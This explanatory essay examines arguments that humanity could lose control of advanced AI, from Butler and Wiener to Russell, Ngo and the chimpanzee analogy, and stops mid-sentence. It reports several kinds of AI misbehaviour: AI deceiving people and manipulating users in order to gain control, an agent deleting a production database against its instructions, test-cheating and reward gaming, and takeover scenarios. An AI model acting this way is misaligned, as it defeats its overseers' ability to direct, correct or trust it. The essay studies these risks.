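# Could humanity lose control of advanced AI? The arguments, the evidence and the case for acting together

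## What is the argument that humans could lose control of AI?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The argument is that AI systems may come to outdo people at most intellectual work, including building AI, that their aims may differ from what people intend, and that people may then be unable to correct or stop them. Some researchers think the result could be catastrophic, and could even be human extinction. Others think that at least one step of the argument fails.

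For about a century the idea appeared mostly in essays, lectures and science fiction, but governments now legislate on it. In a survey of the subject, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most capable AI should report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk.

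### Training, agents and oversight

A conventional computer program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. When it goes wrong, a programmer can usually find the faulty line and change it. Today's leading AI systems are a different kind of object. At the core of each is a model, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. (Their document, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, sets out research priorities for AI safety and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.)

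In simplified terms, learning from data begins with a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers linked by simple arithmetic, which at first produces gibberish. The network receives some text and predicts the next word. A mathematical procedure works out how each number contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly to make the right word more likely next time. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network writes fluently and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge. In further training, called reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, people or automatic graders score the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to make whatever scored well more likely.

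Developers directly choose the data, tasks and scoring used to train a model. They also write rules such as "do not deceive the user", but the model receives these as text to learn from or read, not as code it is bound to follow, so training has to make it follow them reliably. Training produces a file of billions of numbers or more, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Researchers have learned to understand some of the model's inner workings, but far from all.

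An AI agent pursues a task through many steps on its own, using tools such as a computer. If a user asks about a software fault, a chatbot suggests a fix for the user to make, while an agent opens the files, changes them, runs the tests and tries something else if any fail. Agents can also act on the web and hand parts of a task to other agents. Bengio and colleagues include "little to no human oversight" in their definition of an agent.

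Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers, users or society intend, and researchers call a system that lacks it misaligned. Oversight is people's ability to see what the system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. Each can partly make up for weakness in the other. People can live with an imperfectly aligned system if they watch it closely and can switch it off, and they can watch a system less closely if they have good reason to trust it. The argument about losing control concerns what happens when both alignment and oversight are weak.

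### From Butler to Good

On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. It was signed "Cellarius", a pseudonym of Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, evolving far faster than animals or plants. In his account, machines were selected by how useful they were to people, rather than by natural selection. He wrote that people were themselves building the creature that would succeed them in mastery of the earth.

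Butler expected machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, without malice, because they depend on people for fuel and repair. He thought people might even be better off. In his letter, machines gain control because every day more men spend their lives tending them. He ended, with satirical exaggeration, by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that anyone who thought this impossible had shown that the servitude had already begun.

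Once real computers existed, engineers' standard reply to this sort of thing was that a machine does only what it is told. The mathematical physicist Douglas Hartree gave this reply on BBC radio in May 1951, telling listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) examines the transcripts of his talk and four others by British computing pioneers. Jones found that the speakers repeatedly reassured listeners that the work was not leading towards the "electronic brains" of the newspapers. The exception was Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer.

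Turing went further in another talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), written for a BBC discussion programme. He questioned the common claim that nobody can make a machine that thinks for them. Near the end, he suggested that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He referred his audience to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had reworked his letter.

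*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discussed how humans would lose control in more detail than Turing had. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought reassurances like Hartree's were wrong, and cited as evidence a checkers program that adjusted its play based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it, with tactics that person might not have foreseen. In Wiener's view, it had already escaped the "completely effective control" of its maker.

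Wiener worried that a fast machine might finish acting before people saw that something was wrong and could stop it. He compared the human overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Wiener also worried that a machine might be given the wrong purpose. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. If a military machine is trained on war games whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, it may win by those rules at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt must make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

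The last part of the argument came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that, since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

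Later writers often cite this passage as a warning, but Good opened the paper by declaring that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Half in jest, he valued it at a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, while admitting that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative. He also answered a science fiction joke about a machine that refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job, replying that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead. He guessed well about method, expecting the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned by positive and negative reinforcement, so that instructing it would resemble teaching a child.

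### The argument in numbered steps

Nearly everything in the modern argument is already in those four writers. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. AI systems may come to surpass people at most intellectual work, including the development of AI.
2. Greater ability brings greater power over what happens.
3. The aims of such systems may differ from what people intend.
4. People may be unable to correct or stop them.
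5. If that happens, the result could be catastrophic.

The word "most" in premise 1 limits it to systems that do well across a wide range of tasks, up to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Computers have beaten people at single tasks for decades, and a chess program that no human can defeat does not threaten human control. The premise also mentions AI development, which brings in Good's loop. Economists and AI researchers have built growth models to study whether that loop would accelerate.

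Premise 2 connects a system's abilities with its influence. A system that can plan, persuade, write software and earn money better than any person has ways of getting things done that people lack. Defenders of the premise usually support it with what they call the gorilla problem, which is that the survival of gorillas now depends on the decisions of a more intelligent species.

The "aims" in premise 3 need not involve feelings or consciousness. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses "want" in a purely functional sense, in which a corporation can want to maximise shareholder value, and applies it to any AI system that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way. Wiener's bottle factory pursues a goal in this sense. The premise also applies to modern AI training, because developers score a system's behaviour, and behaviour that scores well may come from a different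 aim than the one they intended.

For premise 4, the research group AI Impacts quotes a comparison by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in its *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (x-risk is short for existential risk). An eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone to run it until he grows up. Many adults apply, but he can't tell from interviews, work trials and references which of them have his interests at heart, because a capable swindler does as well on all three as an honest manager. People who train a system much cleverer than themselves by rewarding what looks good to them might be in the child's position. The problem of speed that Wiener raised would make matters worse, because even someone who could tell the difference might do so too late.

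Does the conclusion need all five? Take the premises away one at a time and see what remains.

Without superior ability, a misaligned system is a nuisance that people can outwit. The part of premise 1 about AI development is less essential than the rest, since AI could also overtake people slowly, through human research alone. But it shortens the time people have to notice a problem, which makes premise 4 easier to believe. Without premise 2, a highly capable system might be isolated, producing advice that nobody follows. If people can always correct their systems, then misalignment is a defect, perhaps an expensive one, that developers find and repair.

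Premise 3, the divergence of aims, is needed less for the loss of control than for the harm. If AI systems ran the world just as people would wish, but nobody could take it back from them, humanity would have lost control without any catastrophe. That is not far from the future Butler described. Still, the loss of control is not entirely independent of premise 3, because a system whose aims truly matched people's intentions would presumably let people correct it, and then premise 4 would fail too. Premise 5 is a further step, since someone could accept the first four premises and still expect a tolerable outcome.

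The argument is also modest in its wording. With so many a "may" and a "could", it establishes only that a catastrophe is possible. To turn it into a forecast, one has to estimate how likely each premise is, given that the earlier ones hold, and multiply:

P(catastrophe by this route) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

As an illustration, someone who gives every premise an 80% chance arrives at about 33% for the conclusion, while someone who gives every premise 50% arrives at about 3%. Moderate disagreement about the premises thus becomes a tenfold disagreement about the conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has worked through a chain of this kind with real estimates. A low product means only that humans are unlikely to lose control by this route, and it does not rule out other ways of losing control.

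### Overpowered or outcompeted

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a careful version of the argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. Ngo called his version the second species argument, and it makes four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; their goals will be misaligned with human ones; and developing such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

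The claim about agents makes explicit a condition that the five premises only partly state. The argument works only if the system has aims that extend into the world and over time. A system might surpass every living scientist at answering questions and yet pursue nothing beyond the next answer. It could be misaligned, giving slanted or false answers, without having a reason to resist correction. Ngo also went into more detail than most about what premise 4 depends on: how fast AI develops, how well people can see inside the systems, how tightly they restrict what the systems may do, and how well companies and governments coordinate.

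A 2024 passage by Ngo, which AI Impacts reproduces, describes one way humans could lose control. AI systems first deceive people into thinking that wide deployment is safe. Working as personal assistants, they could then give users biased information and manipulate them emotionally. Users delegate more and more to them, including the design of more advanced AI, until the systems effectively control large corporations.

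That argument relies heavily on deception. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out a version on the AI Impacts page that can mostly do without it. In this version, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people give them most decisions wherever competence matters. Their better judgement also lets them manipulate situations, so they will often be able to take decisions that nobody meant to give them. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future, and a future that people do not control will be bad by human values.

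The argument begins with the example of cars. Human control of cars may soon become a disadvantage, and therefore rare, and the same could happen to every use of human judgement. A system may have enough of an edge if it decides more cheaply or quickly than people, even if it doesn't think better. A firm whose managers insist on making every decision themselves would lose ground to a rival that lets machines decide. Each handover is voluntary and sensible on its own. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made the point in 2014 that direct human control gets harder when machines do nearly all the productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines.

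This version relies much less on premises 3 and 4. Nobody has to build a system that fights its overseers, and oversight may lapse without any dramatic failure, because it costs too much. But the argument relies heavily on its final step, the claim that a future outside human control will be a bad one. Grace, Young and Hart list an objection to an earlier step in their own argument. People already own software that is far better than they are at many things and that makes many "decisions" while carrying out its owners' will, and this does not generally seem to disempower them. The argument therefore depends largely on whether AI systems that make most decisions would still be carrying out somebody's will.

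### What counts as losing control

Stix and colleagues mention a small incident in which an AI system for writing software wiped an entire production database, the live one a business runs on, even though its instructions explicitly forbade any changes. Whether this counts as losing control of AI depends on the definition.

The European code of practice describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A system that deletes what it was ordered to leave alone fits that description, because people can't reliably direct it. Stix and colleagues observe that by this standard loss of control is already happening, and that even a system that cheats to get a high score on a test might qualify.

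In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by about 30 governments, uses almost the same wording. The database case doesn't meet this definition, however much harm it did them, because the people in charge regained control easily. The Singapore definition is otherwise broad. It covers systems that actively undermine control in pursuit of their own goals, as in Ngo's argument, and control that people passively cede, as in Grace's. The loss may involve one system or many, and may happen by accident or because someone intended it.

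Stix and colleagues would rather grade the cases than draw a single line. They place each scenario on two axes. Severity is how many people it affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From these they derive three degrees:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible.
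- Strict loss of control: maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

The wiped database would be a Deviation. That category ends at one billion dollars in damage (about $1.4 billion after inflation), a threshold taken from a United States government assessment of national risks.

Their scale came out of a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Four of these ended in human extinction, and the others included engineered pandemics, war and failures of critical infrastructure. Even the least damaging was estimated at around $30 billion, so none of the scenarios on their chart is a Deviation. The writers who gave enough detail for an estimate were describing much larger events than lost databases. They acknowledge a weakness in the chart, which uses the same damage estimate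 for severity and persistence and so cannot distinguish a short, terrible event from a milder one that nobody can stop.

Chin and colleagues make the more basic objection that writers on loss of control rarely explain what control is, and mostly assume that it means control over the AI. But people care about getting what they need, and a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry even after a great harvest. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does. On this definition, being in control has four requirements.

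To have control, the person or group must be able to set and change goals. They need a working control loop, which repeatedly senses what is going on, decides what to do and intervenes until the goal is reached. They also need enough different ways of responding to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. Wiener's ataxic patient lacks a working control loop because he can act but cannot sense.

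The owner of the database wanted the data to stay as they were, and they did not. Alignment failed because the system acted against its instructions, and human oversight failed because nobody stepped in before the deletion. On this account, the owner did lose control, but only of the database. Chin and colleagues hold that control always belongs to a specific party and exists at a specific level, so a firm can lose control of a database and still control its business.

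Their definition also covers cases that the others would leave out, in which people lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence can no longer do its job, even though no AI system has taken control of it. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that, by this definition, AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time.

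The catastrophic argument depends on the narrower, Singapore sense of "loss of control", because premise 4 concerns systems that people cannot correct afterwards. Loss of control in this sense has not yet happened. Bengio and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that there was growing evidence of the relevant capabilities, including evading oversight, carrying out cyberattacks and doing AI research, but that current capabilities were still insufficient for such a loss of control.

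## What does the comparison with humans and chimpanzees show?

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, though by less than popular stories suggest. Researchers at UMass Amherst reviewed the literature and estimated that chimpanzees have about 1.5 times the strength and power of humans on average. Yet people decide how much forest to clear, whether to punish poachers and where to put reserves, and chimpanzees' survival depends on those decisions. This control comes from the human mind's capacity to talk, plan, invent and organise large numbers of strangers, rather than from strength.

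The strongest form of the comparison with AI needs no theory of what intelligence is. At least one animal, the chimpanzee, has lost control of its future to a relative with a more capable mind, and it could not foresee this, bargain over it or undo it. Several companies are now trying to build minds more capable than human ones. If they succeed, people would be the weaker party, and it isn't obvious why they should fare better than chimpanzees have.

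### Russell's gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, called this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas and humans shared ancestors about ten million years ago, and the human line evolved much bigger brains. Russell writes that the gorillas' "species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", a passage Danny Fortson quotes in his interview with Russell for *The Times*.

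Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that intelligence gives people power over the world and other species. He concludes that, because people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever anyone else wants or does.

Russell thinks people can solve this problem. When Fortson reminded him that humans are the gorillas in this scenario, Russell would not assume that machines will treat people as people have treated other species. Like Wiener, he expects the trouble to come from people giving machines purposes that are slightly wrong. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. As the NZ Herald explains, solving this would also solve the gorilla problem,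 because machines with the right objectives would have no conflict with people.

Russell also uses the chimpanzee comparison to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but that does not protect the chimpanzees. Russell agrees that no single scale fits machines, but argues that one side can dominate without being better at everything, so long as it is better at whatever matters for power. Anyone making this argument must then specify which abilities those are.

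Writers use the comparison to support at least three claims: that greater intelligence brings dominance, that a dominant species can do great harm without being hostile, and that a small difference in the design of a mind can produce a large difference in power. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

### Does the cleverer species win?

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* extends the comparison to other species. Chimpanzees are presumably much cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, yet leopards kill them fairly often, and chimpanzees do not reshape the forest to suit themselves. The writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it or even lives there safely.

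Early humans don't fit the pattern very well either. For most of its history, *Homo sapiens* had much the same brain as today but no agriculture, cities or writing. The writer David Chapman, whom one participant quotes, argues that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies which gave them much more power only began to accumulate a few thousand years ago. This goes too far, since hunter-gatherers with fire, spears and boats had reached Australia and the Americas long before anyone farmed.

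The claim could still hold if intelligence is only one asset among many, like claws or speed, until it reaches a threshold where knowledge accumulates and other assets stop mattering. This fits humans, chimpanzees and leopards. But then being smarter than people would make AI dominant only if there is another such threshold above the human level, which the forum post calls an open question.

Another participant objects that conflicts in nature are often not fights to the finish. A stag often yields to a rival without fighting, and in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, a driver who visibly cannot swerve beats a cleverer one who can. The participant concludes that "stupid can beat smart". That is correct as game theory, but the weaker side needs a credible threat or something the stronger side wants, and chimpanzees have very little of either in dealing with people.

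### Harm without hostility

The easiest claim to support is that a dominant species can do harm without being hostile. The New York Review of Books describes *Homo sapiens* as gradually pushing the few remaining apes into extinction by "reckless behavior". Hardly anyone hates gorillas, but people want the timber, farmland and minerals in the places where gorillas live. A single case is enough, because the claim is only that such harm can happen.

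The Scientific American opinion piece *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (2023) applies the argument to AI. It describes two countries run by AI systems, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country devotes itself to its citizens' every need, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. The second country grows stronger and may eventually take over the first. In this scenario, people lose out because of competition, even though nobody wishes them ill.

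But the same piece points out that older forms of life often survive the arrival of more complex ones. Bacteria survived the evolution of animals and plants, and some came to live in animals' guts. Gorillas survive partly because some people work hard to protect them. How AI systems would treat people depends on the goals those systems pursue, and we can't learn much about those goals from apes.

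### A test for apes and toddlers

Human brains are roughly three times larger than chimpanzee brains. One hypothesis is that the extra size makes people better at thinking in general, with more memory, faster learning and longer plans. Another is that humans have evolved a special talent for learning from one another, and that most other human abilities come from that talent.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the two explanations against each other in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from school, so they had learned only a little of what their culture would later teach them. If humans simply have greater general intelligence, the children should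 have done better on all the tasks, but if the human talent is for social learning, they should have done better only on the social ones.

The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, judging quantities and using tools. In the social ones, participants had to follow someone's gaze, for example, or solve a problem after watching a person solve it. The percentages are correct responses:

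| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, though the chimpanzees were far better at using the stick. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. The widest gap was in learning from a demonstration, the skill culture most depends on.

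There are several reasons for caution. Participants could get some answers right by guessing, so the comparisons between species are more informative than the raw percentages. Humans designed and ran the tests, so the apes had to learn from and communicate with another species, although Herrmann and colleagues report that earlier studies found no significant effect from this. The children also beat the chimpanzees at three tasks about physical causes, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

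The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the toddlers' brains still had years of growth ahead. A tie at those ages can't show that humans and chimpanzees end up with equal raw ability.

Social skill alone is evidently not enough for a species to gain control over others. Herrmann and colleagues mention that domestic dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, yet dogs have not gained such control.

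### Accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the best-known case that people owe their power to culture. In *The Secret of Our Success*, he attributes this power to "collective brains", the ability of human groups to connect with and learn from one another. Hardly anyone could invent the bow, the canoe or the decimal system alone, but people who grow up among others who use them learn them easily, and occasionally someone improves one. Researchers at Gombe in Tanzania found that chimpanzees also make and use tools, but the chimpanzees' improvements mostly don't accumulate.

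If this is right, larger and better-connected populations should gain know-how faster. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports that Henrich finds support for this in studies of traditional tools in Polynesia and Oceania. He also describes isolated groups that shrank and lost the ability to make complex things such as boats. As for individual brains, *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins, 2016) summarises evidence that trained chimpanzees often beat people at remembering digits flashed briefly on a screen, and find the best strategy in a simple guessing game faster than people do. Collins has doubts about the claim that people have no advantage in raw brainpower, and the digit test looks like a narrow basis for it.

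Culture also offers a way that small differences in ability could have large effects. Suppose that each generation copies a skill correctly with probability p. On average, the chain breaks at handover 1/(1 − p), which is the 10th handover if p is 90%, the 20th if it is 95% and the 100th if it is 99%. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on how suddenly AI might advance, argues from this arithmetic that culture may become much more useful quite abruptly as copying improves. Accurate copying is also the key to cumulative culture in the computer simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. Where social learning was already common, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once accuracy passed 85%. Where most individuals learned alone, accuracy had to be close to 100%, although the researchers had deliberately made conditions hard for social learners.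 A modest improvement in copying might therefore be enough for a species to build on its discoveries instead of repeatedly losing them.

In one respect, AI has more of this advantage than people do. A human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train and eventually dies, whereas a developer can make as many exact copies of a trained model as there are computers to run them. In the formula, p is 1, so the chain never breaks. Training also gives models much of human culture from the start.

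However, exact copying only passes on what is in the model at the time. What one copy learns later reaches the others only through notes they can read or through further training. This resembles human culture but is much faster. A thousand identical copies may also have less variety of ideas than a thousand people.

It is also unclear how far AI can build on human culture without people. The most striking evidence that it can is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It started without any human games, and after three days of playing against itself, it had surpassed what people had learned about Go over many centuries. But the rules of Go are fixed, and a computer can play and score millions of games on its own. In medicine or engineering, much knowledge has to come from experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

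### A step that happens only once

The writer Magnus Vinding accepts most of this account of human power but concludes that the analogy fails. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), he argues that two things separate modern people from chimpanzees: symbolic language and technology that builds on itself. Chimpanzees have neither. He argues that AI might have better language and better technology than people, but it could not repeat the step from having neither to having both, because people have already taken it.

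He thinks the same applies to understanding. Chimpanzees have no concepts for understanding human politics or science, whereas people can use physics to reason about the limits on how much a superior machine could compute, and economics and game theory to work out something about how it would grow and compete. People also already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so even a far better mind could improve those predictions only a little.

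The word "zero" is the weak point, because chimpanzees have tools and some traditions. Humans may have crossed the copying threshold rather than leapt from nothing, in which case there could be other thresholds. More importantly, one side can dominate another without any such leap. The peoples whom European empires conquered had language and cumulative technology, as their conquerors did. Disease and local allies contributed much to these conquests, but ships and guns mattered too. For people to lose control, AI would need a decisive lead in the abilities that matter for power, and it could get this just by being faster and better at things people already do.

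Vinding's other argument has the same difficulty. He disputes the popular picture that puts the village idiot and Einstein close together on a scale of intelligence, with AI soon far above both. His example is chess, where human ability varies widely. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference in ratings, a beginner has about 300 points, the best human rating ever is 2,882, and a perfect player might have about 3,600. The best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But the gap that matters for control is the one above the best human, and a player rated 700 points lower wins about 1.5% of the time.

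Vinding is more persuasive when he argues that, if power comes from a whole civilisation, we should doubt that a single machine will suddenly leap ahead of everyone through a better "brain" alone, and should pay more attention to institutions. He adds that this is no reason for complacency about AI.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, the creator of the AI programming library Keras, made a related objection in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always tied to a particular body, upbringing, culture and set of problems. An octopus's intelligence is suited to an octopus's life, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He wrote that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He added that if intelligence alone conferred power, people with exceptionally high IQs would have taken over the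 world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded to Chollet's essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He relies mainly on a comparison with chimpanzees. He says that any argument that nothing can be much smarter than a human must explain why it doesn't also prove that nothing can be much smarter than a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and even the smartest of them don't build rockets, but people have walked on the Moon.

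Chollet had also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers with a coin. One rule for predicting its flips always gives heads a 73% chance. Another, which Laplace made famous, starts in ignorance, and after M heads and N tails it gives

P(heads next) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about 67%. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule predicts about as well as the fixed rule after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with other biases. If the flips repeat in a pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, a person can do better still by noticing it. None of the three does best in every conceivable universe, but some ways of learning are plainly more general than others in a universe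 with regularities, like ours. People are more general than octopuses in this sense, and a machine might be more general than people.

Yudkowsky responds to the point about high IQs by arguing that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so the range of human talent cannot show what a mind that large or fast could do.

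Yudkowsky is right that superhuman intelligence is possible, but that is all the comparison with chimpanzees can settle. He is less convincing about where human power came from. He describes the chimpanzee as a smaller brain running older software, but Henrich's evidence suggests that much of the gap comes from knowledge people pass down, which is close to Chollet's view. However, an AI system starts with libraries' worth of human knowledge and a world full of computers and laboratories, so Chollet's emphasis on environment is less reassuring than he thought.

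### What evolution was selecting for

Within a few million years of separating from the chimpanzees, a short time by the standards of evolution, humans became vastly more capable. Some writers infer that AI could make a similar jump, an influential interpretation that Paul Christiano disputed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving offspring, not for technology, science or culture. Simple changes might have made them far better at culture, but there was no selection pressure for those changes. When evolution began to favour such abilities, they improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, work on making their systems useful all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

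*Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this argument plausible but far from fully convincing. It gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture. Even if they would have, AI developers may have blind spots as large as evolution's. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, much of the field dismissed neural networks, which are now the basis of every leading AI system. The paper gives only a 30% chance that developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement. It acknowledges that both questions are hard to make precise.

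Christiano's argument is about how fast the change happens, not where it leads. If progress were smoother, people would see moderately dangerous systems before very dangerous ones and have some time to learn from them. But he expects even those earlier systems to transform the world radically, and the change he calls "slow" is much faster than what most people mean by the word.

### Gorillas did not design us

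Information Matters recounts Russell's question about whether gorillas, given the choice, would have allowed the human line to branch off. Unlike the gorillas, people have a choice, and this is the largest difference between the two cases. Developers can choose how to train a model, test it in the same situation a thousand times, go back to an earlier version, or decide not to release it.

The advantage is smaller than the word "design" suggests, because developers do not write a model's inner workings. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that training can produce abilities nobody quite intended. In some ways a developer is closer to a dog breeder than to an engineer. Breeders have been fairly good at producing animals that suit them, but they have never had to do so with animals more intelligent than themselves.

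The comparison with apes therefore supports only one premise of the argument about losing control, that greater ability can bring greater power. It shows that this is possible, but we can't estimate a probability from one case, and we can learn little from it about how quickly AI might overtake us. It also doesn't support the premise that AI systems will have aims of their own that conflict with ours. Humans and gorillas compete for land because evolution shaped both to survive and reproduce, while an AI system's aims, if it has any, come from its training.

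## Why would an AI system act against human interests?

Researchers usually worry that an AI system would be indifferent to people, and rarely that it would hate them, as machines in films often do. An indifferent system might pursue some aim when people are in the way or have something useful, and nothing in the aim would count against harming them. Russell writes that a very competent machine, together with people who describe their wishes imperfectly, is enough for a disaster. The machine need not become conscious or invent objectives of its own. *Instrumental Divergence*, by J. Dmitri Gallow, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's aphorism that the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

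An AI system can also do harm by obeying its user. If a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers and it does, the agent has done what its user intended, and the fault is the user's. Russell imagines a "Dr. Evil" who removes an AI system's safeguards to take over the world and ends up destroying it. Controls on who may use a system help against people like this, but they don't correct a system whose own aims are wrong.

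How could a system that its developers meant to be helpful end up with such aims?

### A goal stated wrongly

Russell traces the King Midas problem, in which a machine faithfully pursues an objective that differs slightly from what people want, to the way AI researchers have long defined success. In what he calls the standard model, people write down a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. This works for Go because the rules define winning completely. But nobody has a complete definition of what people want from a hospital or an economy, and people leave much of it unsaid because it seems too obvious to mention. A machine can therefore achieve the objective it was given and still produce a result that people want to undo.

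In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell imagines somebody asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature, and within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test its millions of candidate drugs. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes this story in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), alongside two real cases on a much smaller scale. One simulated agent was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was meant to stack a red toy brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the red brick's height, so it learned to stand the red brick on end instead.

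Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for the owner, who allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the robot does best by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off. But a robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting, and the benefit also shrinks if the owner often misjudges. Russell himself lists several such difficulties, including that people's actions are a poor guide to their preferences, as when a chess player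 who wants to win makes a blunder.

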